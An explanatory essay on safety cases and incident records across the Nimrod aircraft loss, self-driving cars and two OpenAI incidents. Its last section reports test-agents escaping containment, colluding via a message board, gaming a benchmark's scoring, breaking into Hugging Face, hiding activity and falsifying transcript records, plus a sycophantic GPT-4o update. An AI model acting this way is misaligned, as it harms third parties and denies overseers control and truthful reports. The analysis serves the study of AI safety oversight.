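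The result is only as good as the estimate of the inputs the system will receive in use. Engineers can describe a reactor's emergencies in some detail, but listing everything that might appear in front of a camera is much harder. Mathematical proof can settle some narrow questions about a neural network, such as whether small changes to a particular image alter the network's answer, but the computation required grows quickly with its size.

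The limit on claims and the separate system transfer best to AI, because neither requires anyone to understand how the network works internally. An assessor can credit a learned component with little reliability and require a conventional device to detect its dangerous errors. This works only where a simple device can recognise the danger. A pressure sensor can show that a reactor is losing coolant, but no comparable instrument detects whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon.

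## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

At Sizewell B, inspectors refused to credit the software with more reliability than the evidence supported. From September 2002, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) also required safety cases for military aircraft. Yet officials signed off a safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, in which the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards unresolved, including the risk of fire around a hot-air duct. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in that area while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died.

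The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger in time to prevent the loss.

### The fire

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) reports that the crew of XV230 received a fire warning from the bomb bay within 90 seconds of taking on fuel from a tanker aircraft. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the warning. The crew could not control the fire, because they couldn't reach the part of the fuselage where it was burning, which had no automatic extinguishing system.

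The fire started in a "dry bay", a compartment beside a fuel tank that is supposed to stay free of fuel. A duct that could reach 400 degrees ran through it. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leaking coupling. Engineers had created the danger over 20 years. In about 1969 they fitted the duct, in about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through it, and in about 1989 they installed permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

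If the fuel did overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the review, explains that the fuel would have escaped through a valve and reached a duct that were both working as designed. Checking each part separately would not have revealed the danger. Someone had to look at the whole compartment and ask what would happen if fuel got in, which is the kind of question a safety case is meant to raise.

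### From "open" to "tolerable"

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the MOD team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds.

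BAE's engineers had to identify the hazards, grade them and show how each was controlled. They left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk around the duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, the engineers only vaguely recommended further work.

Listing a hazard as open is honest, because it discloses that nobody has yet shown the risk to be under control. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and the review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The MOD team, its customer, could have found out by reading the reports, but it had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ had not read any of the reports when it signed off the work, which according to Haddon-Cave happened during a PowerPoint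 session.

The MOD team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". George Baber, the team's leader, told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Army Technology reports Baber's view that a higher grade would have been correct and would have led to further action. The team had found the risk acceptable despite a gap in the evidence, and the review called the basis for its gradings manifestly inadequate.

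The safety case also contained plain errors of fact about the fire risk, which the Military Aviation Authority lists.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The area had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
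| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

At one leak per million flying hours, a fleet would need more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night to have 30 leaks a year. The discrepancy is smaller if the estimate was for each coupling separately, because an aircraft has many couplings, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the figure far too optimistic.

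Aircrew would have known when the duct was in use, and mechanics would have known about the leaks. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

### "Safe anyway"

According to the review, three organisations let this work through because people in all of them assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They regarded the safety case as documentation of what they already knew. Although the procedure was assurance-based, their own belief in the aircraft's safety was incident-based, so they saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

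Thirty years of flying is only limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if a fleet flies at a steady rate for 30 years without a particular kind of fire, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such fires is one every ten years. The Nimrod's flying was also less steady than this assumes. The aircraft did not have the permanent refuelling equipment for roughly the first 20 years, and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. Aircraft also wear out, so a record from their early years is weaker evidence of their safety later.

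In any case, the Nimrod did not have a clean safety record. The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier losses, including one in which the crew ditched after a fire they could not put out. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, the air-conditioning section of the duct burst on another Nimrod. The review says this should have been a "wake up call". Haddon-Cave also describes how people had grown used to fuel leaks since the 1970s, which safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance. Each leak that didn't start a fire made the next one seem more normal, when it should have been treated as a warning.

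In 1998 an official review team also warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter on this period, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, quotes a note of a meeting that dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Only people who thought the aircraft might be dangerous had to supply substantive evidence.

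Pressure to cut costs made this worse. The MOD's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in about five years, and Baber's team had to save money while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the review, these pressures partly explain the team's failures but do not excuse them.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had created a culture of "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as originally designed rather than in their current condition. Auditors paid more attention to the process than to whether the argument was sound. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

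The inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, had already heard much the same about railway safety cases. A former railway inspector told it that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, and still called them "invaluable" in 2017. He wanted the MOD to write them in-house, make them much shorter, and give maintainers and aircrew a major role. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government planned to create a new military aviation authority.

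The new name did not catch on. The authority's manual still uses "safety case", and acknowledges that safety cases are too often just a store of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim. The most useful remedy is probably the role for crews and mechanics, because they could have corrected at least two of the errors in the table.

### Confirmation bias or lax enforcement

Some engineers think the problem lies in safety cases themselves. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her main objection, set out in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The objection applies equally to AI developers who write their own safety cases, as Google DeepMind did for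 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson adds that most published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

The Nimrod fits this account well. All four errors in the table made the aircraft look safer than it was, whereas simple carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction. The pattern is not conclusive, because crash investigators have little reason to list hazards that someone rated too high.

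Leveson prefers a prescribed process, arguing that developers who must follow set steps do not choose what to tell the regulator. That claim is too strong, because someone still has to judge whether each step was done properly, and the Nimrod team turned even a safety case into a box-ticking exercise. An engineer who replied on the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias in safety-case work and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. But Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. If so, the practical answer is to make someone argue against the claim that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a safety case also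 cover why the system might be unsafe.

The other reading is that the rules were adequate and nobody enforced them. According to the review, QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations and standards, and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) team ignored its own safety management plan and failed to appoint a proper independent auditor. The MOD now requires a safety case to show that every identified risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. An official who had applied that rule at the 2004 handover would have sent 40% of the hazards back to BAE. The official would have needed no special insight into psychology, because the reports listed those hazards as open.

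Lax enforcement explains the 2004 sign-off better than bias does, but it doesn't fully explain what came next. Once the MOD team had rated H73 "tolerable", a rule that open hazards block approval could no longer stop the aircraft from flying. Such a rule can also make things worse by giving a team under pressure a reason to close hazards on weak grounds. It works only if someone outside the team has the knowledge to challenge a grading and the authority to reject it. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, observed that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can review it critically.

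### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Both supporters and critics of safety cases point to offshore oil. In July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in 1992. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that the recurring major accidents there have since stopped. But Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement".

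Neither comparison is strong evidence. Governments tend to require safety cases in industries that are already dangerous, so high accident rates there may have led to the requirement rather than resulted from it. Zotov's before-and-after comparison is somewhat better. If major accidents had averaged one a decade and nothing had improved, the chance of seeing none between 1992 and 2021 would be about 5.5%. That would suggest that the North Sea became safer. But a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha changes equipment, training and management as well as regulation, and we can't separate their effects using the accident count.

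Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some of Leveson's criticisms but take confirmation bias seriously. They point out that, as with safety cases, nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth the cost. The lack of evidence is therefore not a reason to prefer a prescribed process, which usually has no better evidence behind it.

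## Self-driving cars: safety cases and road records

Major accidents on oil platforms are too rare for accident counts to show whether safety cases prevent them. Car crashes are far more common. In 2013, they killed 32,719 people and injured about 2.3 million on American roads, so a large fleet of self-driving cars soon builds up a record to compare with human driving. An unsafe car also mostly hurts the people near it, and its operator can take it off the road the same day. If an incident-based standard is reasonable for any technology, it should be reasonable for self-driving cars.

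### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n bound, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and if there were a single death, they would have to drive further.

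That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes no deaths and requires showing only that the car is no worse than human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances for harder versions and for more common kinds of harm, all at 95% confidence.

| What the driving must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
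| No worse than humans, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements over human drivers take more miles to demonstrate. Showing that a car's death rate is 5% below the human rate would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety through test driving before launch, and they recommend pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

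The injury column is much more encouraging. The 100-car fleet covers about 22 million miles a year, and at the human rate it would injure about 17 people, or one every three weeks. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would injure someone about every two days, and their operator would know within a month. At ten times the human death rate, the fleet would cause an average of 0.2 deaths in that month. Finding out this way would do less harm than it would with a reactor or an airliner.

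The people hurt under this approach never agreed to take part. The approach also works only if injury rates are a fair guide to death rates. A car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving fast could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

### The cost of waiting

Holding a car back until it is nearly perfect also leads to deaths if the car is already safer than the people who would drive instead. Kalra and Groves (2017) estimate how many in RAND's *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, using a model of road deaths. They compare a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait for 75% or 90%. The comparison covers 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how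 fast they improve.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release saved thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the short term, early release led to fewer deaths than waiting in nearly all the conditions explored. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. The totals were sometimes comparable, but in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

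Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove a tenth of that and were 10% safer than people, they would save roughly 330 lives a year, and if they were 90% safer, roughly 2,900. Waiting for the safer cars means losing the 330 lives a year in the meantime, which could save more lives overall only if waiting made the safer cars arrive sooner. RAND's researchers expect waiting to delay them, because cars that are on the road earlier can also improve earlier.

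The argument is good, but it assumes the 10% improvement is already known and gives no way to establish it. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a car's death rate is 10% below human drivers' rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so before launch no regulator could apply the permissive policy as stated.

A regulator can still act on a best guess. If a slightly better car would save about as many lives as a slightly worse one would lose, the release rule puts the threshold at 50%, so the regulator should allow the car if it is more likely to be better than worse. In the earlier weapon example, the threshold was about one in 10,000. Launching with a few cars in one city also limits the loss from a wrong guess. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this approach "confidence bootstrapping" and think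 it is inevitable. The same method let airliner fleets grow on a record of clean flights.

Releasing self-driving cars early saves no lives if a bad crash then gets them banned, so even an impatient developer has a reason to check the cars first.

### Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to catch such mistakes, but she had been looking at her phone.

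The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A state official who had asked for a safety case would have discovered this without a crash, and might well have asked how the car handled jaywalkers.

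Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles by then. Human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance, so a single death was a strong sign that something was wrong, although one event is not enough to establish a rate.

The Cruise case was largely about what the company told people after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

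Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

The dragging showed a serious fault in the software, which had moved the car without recognising that a person was underneath. Without that detail, the event looked like a crash that another driver had caused. An incident-based standard depends on someone hearing about the incident, and here the company held nearly all the evidence.

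### Proof before launch

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain. It has long lists of hazards and common mistakes, on topics such as sensor faults, gaps in training data, maintenance and road users who break the rules. The developer must deal with each item or explain why it doesn't apply. An assessor independent of the design team then checks the result.

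The developer must also keep measuring whether its assumptions hold once the cars are on the road. If the safety case assumes that the car nearly always stops for a school bus, every failure to stop counts against the case, even when no child is there. This is much better than waiting for injuries. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a crash rate or a number of test miles, so a regulator still has to decide how safe is safe enough.

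American federal law requires no such document. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall if it finds a defect. After Tempe, the NTSB urged NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments and to evaluate them. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), these assessments remain voluntary, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, so the federal standard is mostly based on incidents.

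California's approach is assurance-based. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to launch. For ordinary cars, each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, which covers at least 14 areas according to Covington. Before it grants a launch permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

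Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little. By the 3/n bound, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 30 per million miles, about eight times the human rate in the cities where Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, operates. Nearly all the assurance has to come from the safety case, but the DMV receives only a description of it. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the supporting evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, so a company need only describe how that evidence supports its argument. This choice is worrying given the Nimrod case, where the open hazards were in reports that the MOD team did not read carefully. The DMV can bring in outside experts, and the quality of its review depends heavily on whether it does.

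The DMV has improved its reporting rules. Companies used to report every time the automated mode switched off, even when a test driver took over as a precaution. The DMV found that it could learn little about safety from these reports, and it now asks companies to report failures that stop the system from driving reliably.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires approval before launch. The government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots earlier. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

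### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published crash data for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Those miles were on surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
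| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from a standard calculation for counts of rare events, and they treat the human rate as known exactly. In an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

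Waymo compares its crash rate with that of everyone driving a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same counties. It weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent cars with modern driver assistance. This answers the possible objection that Waymo's cars are new and many of the others are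 old.

The average crash rate also includes drunk drivers, who don't meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Kalra and Paddock report that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, 10% distraction and 2.5% fatigue. As a rough check, if we removed all 53.5% from the 58 serious crashes expected, 27 would remain, and Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer. This probably favors human drivers, because some crashes involve more than one of these factors and are removed more than once.

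Researchers outside the company found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below the human rate, with 81% fewer injury crashes. But Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 4% above the human rate in Austin, where the sample was small.

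No other company's record can support such a comparison. The IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but neither published its driverless mileage, so those counts don't show how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies, which doesn't require mileage but can't measure crash rates. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, and this may help safety assessment more than the mileage minimum does.

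Waymo's record is useful because the company publishes its mileage, federal rules require it to report crashes, and police records provide a baseline for human drivers. Most of the errors are also recoverable. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. The company can learn from hundreds of minor collisions before it has many serious ones.

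Deaths are still too rare to measure. The 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes a record with no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison. It has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company's own simulator and covers only crashes that human drivers had.

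Some of the figures for single cities also look stronger than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. At the human rate, its cars would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, and the chance of having none would be below one in 10,000. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and the chance of having none would be 15%, so that result could easily be luck.

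An average can also hide who bears the risk. In the post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that people will also care about negligent driving and about risk that moves from one group to another. Waymo's data on pedestrians are reassuring so far about such shifts in risk, with seven injury crashes compared with the 93 predicted by the human rate. But crash data omit some harms. The Verge Today mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The incident did not appear in the figures because the car hit nothing.

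### Old miles and new software

All these numbers pool miles from many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that the cars keep changing, so old miles may not reflect how the current cars drive. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting them by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. About a third of the 271.3 million miles do date from the first half of 2026.

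The record of a single version can quickly reveal a general decline in safety, but not a rare and deadly fault. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts the total at just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet was covering nearly four million miles a week. Suppose an update to every car made them no better than human drivers. Over the next nine days, or five million miles, they would have about 19 injury crashes instead of the usual three or four, and the company would notice. But they would have only one serious crash on average, with a 35% chance of none.

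Miles driven by an earlier version of the car remain just as informative after a change to the passenger app, but new sensors, or a new method of recognising objects and predicting their movements, could make them much less informative. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad fixes also applies. A developer can rerun old situations in simulation to see whether the new version handles them, but this helps only with known dangers.

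Even a fix for a known fault needs evidence that it works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash counts alone would not have shown that the cars were failing to stop for school buses.

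Driving on a new type of road is a bigger change than most updates. Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025, but its published comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. In May 2026 regulators restricted the freeway service after cars drove into construction zones. Waymo made changes and brought the service back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

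On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV was right not to wait for any, because a car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed can kill road workers, and the earlier fix had failed. The 271.3 million miles driven on surface streets could not resolve that concern. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

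## Two OpenAI incidents: the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in

If an update made Waymo's cars worse at driving, the company would see more crashes within days. Chatbot developers have no equivalent of a crash count, because people use chatbots in private and a harmful answer can look much like a good one. The developer learns of a failure only if someone recognises and reports it.

OpenAI has published accounts of two failures that its tests did not prevent. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage anger and impulsive decisions, then withdrew it within days. In July 2026, models it was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own models were responsible.

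### An update that users liked

The 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of a sound answer. The danger came from the combination, as it did with the Nimrod's hot-air duct and refuelling equipment.

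Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability, personality and usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem.

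No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process. The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease. It relied on the numbers, and has since said that this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. By Kaur's likelihood ratio, a result supports the view that a model is good only if a good model is more likely than a bad one to produce it. Users may like a model that tells them what they want to hear at least as much as a sound one. A larger A/B test would have had the same problem.

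OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that there was a problem. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It would block one based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals such as testers' unease, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

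The value of the promise depends on how often testers feel uneasy about good updates. Suppose 10% of updates are bad, and a bad one does four times as much harm as a good one does good. Under the release rule, OpenAI should then hold back an update if the chance that it is bad exceeds 20%. If testers feel uneasy about 50% of bad updates and 10% of good ones, their unease raises that chance from 10% to 36%, and OpenAI should hold the update back. If they feel uneasy about 40% of good ones instead, the chance rises only to 12%, and OpenAI should release it. OpenAI's account gives neither rate. To measure them, the company would have to record its testers' reactions to every update, including the good ones.

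An assessor who counted missing tests as failures would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement for airliner software to the tests that check it, and doing the same here would have shown that the sycophancy requirement had no test. The assessor would have known only that nobody had checked for sycophancy, not that the update was sycophantic. Delaying the update would have done little harm, because the earlier version was still running and writing a test for a known problem doesn't take years.

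Such a rule would block every launch if it applied to every gap, because a chatbot can misbehave in countless ways and an assessor can always name another missing test. A workable version would cover the requirements that the developer has written down and the risks that its own staff have raised. Both included sycophancy, but the rule would still miss a fault that nobody had thought of.

### The break-in

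In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. It ran thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each use software tools to work through a task. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

The agents got around both restrictions. They communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet, and used security flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

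| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in a shared service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairs |
| 8 July | The service is back, and agents regain internet access the same day |
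| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in, and discloses this a day later |

With OpenAI's permission, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

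The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained a passing answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and then joined it.

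Early accounts of an incident can be wrong about basic facts. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious plan to cheat, and said that they had spent days trying to hide it.

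The outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. Their scope excluded the earlier events in training and the company's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they did.

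### Gaps that OpenAI could have filled

Some people had expected an incident like this. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that it was bound to happen. In June, METR (2026) was already rating incidents by how far an agent had knowingly overstepped its limits, for example by breaking out of a test environment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

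The agents' particular escape route was much harder to foresee. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that held them, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. If an assessor had asked only whether the company had tested its containment, OpenAI would have truthfully answered yes.

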